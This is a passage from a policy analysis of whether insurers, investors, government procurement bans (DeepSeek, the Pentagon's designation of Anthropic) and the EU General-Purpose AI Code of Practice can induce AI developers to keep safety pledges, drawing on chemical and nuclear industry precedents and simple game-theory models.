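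Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks the insurance industry could bear a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers also have little history to help them estimate how often such errors will happen.

Anthropic similarly warned prospective shareholders in its IPO filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A developer also has little reason to pay for cover far beyond its own assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. Insurance therefore encourages precautions against medium-sized accidents. These precautions may also help against larger ones, but an insurer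 with a $50 million policy limit has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

### Could investors insist on safety?

A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has a better reason than most customers to care about other people's losses. Suppose it holds 1% of every listed company. A hasty release that adds $2 billion to a developer's value but costs other companies $5 billion would leave the fund $30 million worse off, so the fund should want the developer to wait.

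Investors who want a company to wait may have no way to make it do so. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, as The Tech Portal notes, and shares held mainly by strategic partners carry almost no votes, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders of Alphabet and Meta also hold most of the votes in their companies.

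This protects a company from shareholders who want it to speed up as well as those who want it to slow down. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace Anthropic's training and "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Whether he keeps that promise is largely up to him and the other founders.

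Shareholder proposals can still embarrass a company, although they are usually advisory. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American federation of unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it. The proposals won about 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. That is a lot for a proposal management opposes, but the shareholders were voting for disclosure, which costs a company far less than delaying a product.

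Investors have more power when a company needs their money. They could refuse to fund a developer without an audited safety framework, or a stock exchange could refuse to list the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025 to make raising money easier, it accepted safety conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, not from investors. One condition was that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety matters. The attorneys general had power over the restructuring because a charity controlled OpenAI.

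One investor's refusal to buy shares has little effect on a company that is popular with other investors. Anthropic's IPO filing described "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available. The price opened at $111.50, above the $83 that the first buyers had paid. Investors may have taken the risks into account and still thought the shares cheap. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does. Index funds have to buy whatever their index contains.

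### Responsible Care: a pledge without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the first major study.

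King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports required by American law. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same business. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the programme may not have made members worse, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over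 the period, so members could truthfully advertise large improvements that had little to do with the pledge.

A customer that insisted on a Responsible Care member would therefore have been more likely to get a dirty supplier than a customer that chose at random. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had more to gain from the protection of membership. An AI pledge could attract careless developers for the same reason if buyers or insurers rewarded developers for signing without checking their safety practices.

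The association later replaced the original codes with a management system, and from 2005 members had to have outside certifiers check their facilities. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the research helped the programme achieve its promise. However, later studies did not find clear benefits from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

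One likely reason is that the certifiers checked a management system, and a plant can have an orderly system and still pollute. The White House Accord's external audits could have the same weakness if auditors confirm that a developer has controls without testing how well they work.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that an accident at one utility could ruin them all. Every American company that operates a nuclear plant has belonged to it since.

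INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, and gives the plant a score. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes what happens if a utility ignores the findings. INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a utility, but suspension would have made it harder for the utility to get insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read the inspection reports, which are otherwise confidential.

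The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs these private penalties with its power to shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none, and workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their former level. These are INPO's own figures, and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemicals.

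### What AI developers lack

AI companies could copy the nuclear industry's inspections. They might not want engineers from rival laboratories inspecting them, but independent evaluators could show their findings to an insurer without publishing any secrets. The conditions that made nuclear operators take inspections seriously are harder to reproduce.

One source of pressure is insurance that a company cannot operate without. The NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* requires reactor operators to show that they can pay for an accident, whereas an AI developer can release a model without insurance against a catastrophe. American nuclear operators must also contribute if another operator's accident exceeds its private insurance. Reddy, who writes about AI liability, thinks this gives each operator a reason to watch the others. A similar rule for AI would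 make one developer's carelessness expensive for all the others, including those that had not signed a pledge.

American developers also need no licence to train or release a model, so an evaluator has no equivalent of the NRC to turn to. Utilities had less to lose by sharing what they knew, because most did not compete for customers when they founded INPO. Nuclear safety also often pays for itself. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some AI precautions pay for themselves too, but delaying a profitable model usually does not.

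Even INPO has trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some said it was too early to commit, and another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Those that haven't joined may do so when they need insurance, because insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. A new AI developer can grow very large before it needs insurance that depends on similar standards.

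## Could governments do it through device bans and procurement?

A government can stop using a developer's models within days, and it can make its contractors stop too. Governments did this to China's DeepSeek in 2025, and the US Defense Department did it to Anthropic in 2026. But DeepSeek could do little to get most of the bans lifted, and the Defense Department excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on its model. To support a safety pledge, a government would have to tie its purchases to a safety standard that any developer could meet.

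### Ways to exclude a supplier

| Instrument | Who imposes it | Legal ground | Speed | How a supplier gets back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban | A minister, governor or agency head | Control over the government's own equipment | Days | Officials change their minds |
| Decision not to buy | The purchasing agency | Ordinary contract law | Days to months | It makes a better offer |
| Debarment | A US agency official | Purchasing rules on fraud and other misconduct | Months, after notice and a chance to reply | It fixes the problem, or the term ends |
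| Supply-chain-risk designation | A US agency head, such as the secretary of defense | National security statutes | At once, if the agency head finds it urgent | It persuades the agency or a court |
| Purchasing condition | An agency, a president or a legislature | Contract terms, regulation or statute | Months to years | It meets the condition |

Debarment and purchasing conditions suit a safety pledge best, because both depend on what the supplier does. The faster instruments give officials more discretion, so a company has less reason to think better behaviour will protect it.

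### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released the model that made it famous on 20 January 2025. Italy, Texas and Taiwan acted against it within two weeks.

| Government | What it did | Main stated concern | What could lift the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, January 2025 | Poor answers about what it collected and where it kept it | Complying with data protection law |
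| Texas | Banned it from state devices, January 2025 | Chinese access to data | Little, while the company was Chinese |
| Taiwan | Told public agencies not to use it, January 2025 | Data leaking to China | The same |
| Australia | Removed it from government systems, February 2025 | Data collection and orders from a foreign government | The same |
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads, February 2025 | Sending users' data abroad without consent | Fixing the privacy problems |
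| Czech Republic | Banned it in public administration, July 2025 | Chinese companies' duty to cooperate with the state | Little, while the company was Chinese |

In its annual defence law of December 2025, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer.

Governments imposed most of these measures because of who controlled the company. Hiring a safety auditor would not have freed DeepSeek from Chinese law. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, but governments still acted against it. The United States put Zhipu AI on an export blacklist eight months after it signed the Seoul commitments. The governments may have been right about the security risk, but companies have no reason to join a pledge to avoid a penalty if changing their conduct can't remove it.

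A conditional measure led DeepSeek to change its practices in South Korea. The privacy regulator told the company what was wrong, and DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, let users refuse to have their prompts used for training, and stopped sending prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance. Downloads resumed in late April 2025, about ten weeks after the suspension. Italy's competition authority similarly closed an inquiry in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers might be false. These changes demanded little of DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence that a company would delay a model to regain a market. But in both cases the regulator had asked for something specific and offered something in return.

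The bans' effect on use is hard to measure because they mostly covered officials' devices, and the app's popularity would probably have faded anyway after its first few weeks. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so American cloud companies could offer the model from their own data centres without DeepSeek seeing users' data. A ban on the app addresses the data problem but does not affect most of the model's users.

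### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

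| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he will designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
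| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and notifies it |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to court in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
| 8 April | The Washington court refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
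| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week. No other party that might penalize a developer has acted so fast.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law, rather than suppliers, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In a brief supporting the government, described in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk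 even if it never intends sabotage.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It told the department that it did not object to the operation Michael mentioned. It also submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts or change a model after delivering it.

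### Two laws and two rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon in public. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

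The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They worried that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

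The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently and partly because they focused on different moments. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered, while the Washington majority was concerned with what the company could train into a model beforehand. Both can be right. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but a test may miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation.

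The courts disagree about the government's motive. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and pointed out that the department had kept dealing with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety.

The FASCSA designation remains in force. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation covers the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that the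 company now offers its cybersecurity model, Mythos 5.2, to approved public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud.

### Could Anthropic have avoided the penalty by giving way?

Hegseth's ultimatum implied that it could. Michael still blamed Anthropic's terms of service in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On this account, the penalty depended on Anthropic's conduct, and the company could have ended it by dropping its limits.

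But the government's lawyers told the California court that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgements into a model regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

OpenAI's experience makes it even harder for other developers to tell which limits are safe to keep. The company says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Perhaps OpenAI's wording leaves the military more freedom than the limits Anthropic asked for. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Or perhaps the Pentagon objected more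 to how Anthropic behaved than to what it asked for.

### Why penalizing limits works against a pledge

None of the joint AI pledges requires limits on military use, so the Pentagon was not punishing Anthropic for keeping a pledge. But the Washington court's reasoning could endanger pledges. Developers train models to refuse help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a safety framework may require such training. If officials can treat any trained refusal as manipulation, a government customer can penalize a company for a safeguard it promised to adopt. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

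The majority's supporters can answer that a purchaser has to know whether a product will work, and that a refusal in combat is just as dangerous when the motives are good. That is a strong argument for buying something else, but a weaker one for a designation, because a designation also affects the supplier's other customers.

The six-firm example shows the effect on a pledge. Without a penalty, all six firms can sustain a restraint of 2 each. Suppose a government now charges each firm p for every unit of restraint. If each holds back by x, leaving now saves a firm px on top of the x²/2 it saved before, so it stays if

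x ≥ x²/2 + px, which means x ≤ 2(1−p).

With a charge of 0.5, the six firms can sustain a restraint of only 1 each, and their total falls from 48 to 27, or to 24 after paying the charges. With a charge of 1, the pledge collapses.

Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance could escape their penalty by leaving, but a developer that left the pledge would still face this one until it gave up the precaution itself.

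### How much would exclusion cost a developer?

Losing direct sales to the government would barely hurt a leading developer. The full $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was a little over one day's revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate, or about 0.2% of annual revenue if spread over two years. OpenAI signed a Pentagon agreement with the same ceiling in June 2025, for about a year. The whole amount would be roughly 1.5% of the $13 billion or so it earned in 2025. These figures cover only one contract per company. Both companies also sell to other agencies, but some of those sales bring in almost nothing. In August 2025, for example, both offered their models to federal agencies for a nominal $1.

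By comparison, a delay that reduced Anthropic's revenue by 5% for one quarter would cost it about $800 million. Exclusion from government sales would threaten a newcomer much more. A company with revenue of $500 million a year would lose a fifth of it by losing a government contract worth $100 million a year.

Contractors' reactions make the penalty much larger than the loss of government business alone. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion, the indirect loss would be 30 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. A company claiming harm in court has reason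 to estimate high, but these reactions suggest that the damage did spread beyond military work.

FASCSA's contract clause forbids contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that includes an accounting program that runs on Claude, so the National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the clause requires.

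Hegseth's original order would have hurt Anthropic far more. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and they also rent Anthropic much of its computing power. If the order had forced them to end all business with Anthropic, the company might have lost its data centres as well as its customers. Lin found no legal authority for this order, which was the government's most powerful threat.

Anthropic kept its two limits, and investors kept backing it. The Washington court noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. But the California court had suspended the broadest measures within a month, so we cannot tell whether Anthropic would have kept its limits if all the measures had stayed in force. When the Washington judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation in April, they described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company",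 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### A purchasing rule that would fit the theory

A government that wanted to support a safety pledge could write a rule like this:

1. Any developer of frontier models has to pass an independent audit before the government buys its models, whether directly or inside a contractor's product. The audit covers matters such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights.
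2. A developer qualifies by passing the audit, whether or not it has signed a pledge.
3. A developer that fails gets the findings and time to fix them. If it does not, it loses new contracts first and existing ones later.
4. It becomes eligible again as soon as it passes.
5. An agency may decline to buy a model that doesn't suit its needs, but it may not designate a developer a security risk for a safeguard that the standard requires.

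The rule would probably give developers enough reason to accept audits, but not long delays. If an audit costs $50 million a year and half the revenue from government sales is profit, a developer needs $100 million a year in those sales to break even. Developers would have considerably more to lose if the rule also covered contractors' products, as Anthropic's case suggests.

Parts of this already exist in US federal procurement. Cloud services need an independent security assessment to obtain a federal authorization called FedRAMP. In June 2025, Claude received this authorization for some of the most sensitive unclassified work. Since November 2025, the Pentagon has also been phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which makes contracts depend on how well a company protects sensitive information. Some contractors may assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor.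 The defence law of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to build them into existing schemes such as this certification.

These rules come close in form, but they mainly protect the government's own systems and data. A developer could meet them and still release a model that helps an amateur make a weapon. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity set up testing run by the National Security Agency. This testing is closer to what a pledge would need, but it is voluntary. Making it a condition of sale would turn it into an outsider penalty.

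### Political use and changes of government

A government can use its purchasing power to enforce almost any standard. President Biden's administration issued rules on managing the risks of purchased AI in autumn 2024, and President Trump's replaced them about six months later. In December 2025 the White House told agencies to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Some of the documents agencies must now request, such as a summary of how a model works and its known limits, would also help a safety auditor. But if a developer spent heavily to satisfy one administration, the next might want something else or regard the earlier effort as a fault.

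A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order. The cybersecurity certification survived three administrations, partly because it requires specific technical controls that neither party has much reason to oppose. But it took about six years to go from announcement to contracts, longer than ChatGPT had been public when the scheme took effect. An AI standard that took that long to introduce would be useless without regular technical updates, and whoever controlled the updates could also politicize them.

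An independent standards body, notice before exclusion and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. Anthropic received no notice or hearing before Trump and Hegseth announced its exclusion. Fair procedures would slow the penalty but make it a more useful inducement, because a company will pay for an audit only if it expects to keep its customers after passing.

A government may also waive the rule when it wants a particular model badly enough. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting where he threatened to exclude it, and then allowed up to six months to replace it. If the best model came from a developer that had failed its audit, officials would face strong pressure to grant an exception. Refusing would be easier if at least two other suppliers had already passed.

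## Did the European Union's inducements get AI companies to sign its code of practice?

Nearly all the largest Western developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including some that had complained about it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The inducements to sign probably helped a little, but they were limited because the AI Act also binds companies that refuse the code.

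### A voluntary way to obey a compulsory law

Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the code or by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance in both cases.

| Article of the AI Act | What it does |
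|---|---|
| 53 | Requires all providers to document their models, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data |
| 55 | Requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers |
| 56 | Provides for codes of practice that spell out these duties |
| 91 to 93 | Let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to fix it or take it off the market |
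| 101 | Allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model can pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53. The chapter on safety and security covers Article 55, and only the few companies with the most advanced models need it. They promise to:

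- write a safety framework that sets out in advance which risks they will accept;
- assess at least four dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions;
- go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable;
- protect the model's weights from theft;
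- give the AI Office a report on each model;
- report serious incidents, within two days if an incident severely disrupts critical infrastructure and within five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach.

The promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable could require a company to withhold a model, whereas the White House Accord never requires this. But as with the Seoul commitments, each company decides what counts as acceptable. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. For example, two companies might disagree about how much testing a model needs, and the Act doesn't require either company to disclose its answer as a choice.

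### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *General FAQ* and its other guidance describe how it treats companies that sign and companies that don't.

| | Signatory | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Proving compliance | Follows the code, and the AI Office checks that it does | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Scrutiny | Benefits from "increased trust" | May receive more requests for information and for access to its models |
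| First year, to August 2026 | The AI Office treated unfinished measures as good faith | No such promise |
| Fines | The Commission has to take commitments under the code into account | Has no such commitments to offer |
| Influence | Can join a taskforce that discusses how to apply the code | Has no seat as a signatory |

Signing the code does not make a company immune from enforcement. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, says that signing brings a presumption of compliance, but the Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow formal European standards. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the code does not guarantee compliance. The first year's leniency was also less generous than it sounds, because the Commission could not yet fine any provider under these rules.

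Suppose a company thinks signing would lower its chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point, a figure invented for illustration. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be around $6 billion, so signing would be worth $60 million. For OpenAI, with revenue of about $13 billion, it would be worth $3.9 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company that earns €100 million. Signing could also raise the risk of a fine, because it is easier to catch a company breaking precise promises.

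Losing access to the European market could cost a company far more than a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model. It can do this whether or not the company has signed the code, so the threat gives companies a reason to obey the law but only an indirect reason to sign.

### How much more than the law can a code require?

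The six-firm example shows why an inducement of this kind has limited power. Suppose a law requires every firm to hold back by y, and a code asks signatories to hold back by x. A firm that signs saves s in paperwork and legal risk. If one firm refuses, the code's terms stay the same and the other firms keep to them, so the firm compares only its own costs. Signing pays if

x²/2 − y²/2 ≤ s.

With s = 1, the code can go only slightly beyond the law before firms prefer to prove compliance in their own way.

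| Restraint the law requires | Most the code can ask | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4.24 | 0.24 |

When the law requires 2, doubling the saving from signing raises the limit from 2.45 to 2.83, while doubling the legal requirement raises it to 4.24. The depth of such a code therefore comes mostly from the law behind it, provided someone enforces that law.

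This makes it important whether the code asks for more than the Act. The European Commission maintains that it adds no obligations. Meta disagreed.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

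Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, so the list has since become shorter. The firms no longer listed are small, and the Commission's page gives no reasons for their absence. None of the large developers has left, although signatories may withdraw at any time.

#### Meta

Meta announced its refusal to sign the code on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that the code would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it.

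Uncertainty is an odd reason for staying out, because lawyers at William Fry thought the final code left open questions for companies that don't sign, as Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports. But Meta had a point that the code goes further than the Act. Article 55 requires developers to test their models but does not expressly require outside testers, whereas the code generally does. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, now describes external testing as a duty under the Act itself.

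If the Commission interprets the Act in light of the code, a company cannot avoid the code's standard by refusing to sign. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, similarly found that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta would still be free to dispute that interpretation in court without having promised to follow the code.

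Meta also cannot avoid the safety rules by publishing its models' weights. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it claims matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If that is true, the safety duties almost certainly apply to the model.

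Meta has signed another European code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to the Croatian site Bug (*I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*). Like the code on general-purpose models, it is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act. Meta's decision to sign suggests that it objected to the terms of the earlier code rather than to codes of this type. Enforcement was also only weeks away by then, which may have changed Meta's calculation.

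#### xAI

A company that signs only part of the code gets the benefits only for that part. xAI signed the safety chapter at the end of July 2025, saying that it supported AI safety. It described other parts of the Act and the code as profoundly harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions as overreach. Because it signed only the safety chapter, it has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

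If the Commission had allowed companies only to accept or reject the whole code, xAI might not have signed any of it. A pledge that combines safety with an unrelated dispute can lose members who have no objection to its safety terms. This doesn't explain why Meta didn't sign, because Meta could also have signed the safety chapter alone.

Signing also gave xAI no protection under other European laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The investigation concerned sexual images that users had made with xAI's model Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

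#### Chinese developers

No major Chinese developer has signed the code. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are all absent, though Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. The AI Act applies to them when they offer general-purpose models in Europe, but the threat of a fine is weaker against a company with few staff or assets there. A market ban would also come too late for models whose weights have been published, because the developer cannot take back copies that European users have already downloaded.

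### Did weaker terms bring companies in?

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in July 2024. The more than 1,400 participants included developers, copyright holders and campaigners. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final text followed three drafts and missed its planned date of May 2025.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that the safety rules name | November 2024: six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research | Four, without those two |
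| Training data that others collected | March 2025: reasonable efforts to find out whether the collectors had respected website owners' wishes | No such measure |
| Number of safety commitments | March 2025: 16 | 10 |

The change to the rules on training data is the clearest concession, because it removed work developers would otherwise have had to do. The shorter list of dangers is a smaller concession, because companies still have to consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the final text treats automated research as a capability that could make other dangers worse. The number of commitments fell mostly because the drafters merged them. For example, outside evaluation was a separate commitment in March and became part of the rules on testing.

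The drafters asked somewhat less of signatories but kept the central safety duties. This was probably a better way to attract more signatories than making the whole code vague. We cannot tell how many companies signed because of the concessions, since the drafters offered the final text and the inducements to everyone at the same time.

### Would the companies have signed anyway?

Companies that disliked the code but signed it are the best evidence that the inducements worked. A week before the code was published, The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called it unworkable. Mistral and Black Forest Labs had joined more than 45 companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission refused. Google, Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the code, though Google continued to warn that the rules could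 slow AI in Europe.

These companies had reasons to exaggerate their objections while the code was still in draft. But they behaved as we would expect if the inducement depended on a binding law. Once the law was certain to apply, the code was the easier way to comply with it.

It is harder to credit the inducements for the signatures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, because all four had already signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, which offered no comparable legal advantage. Of Seoul's 16 original signatories, eight signed the whole European code and xAI signed part of it. The seven that did not sign include Meta, Samsung and Zhipu AI. The European code attracted fewer of these companies despite its inducements, but it also requires more of them, and some may have no general-purpose model on the European market.

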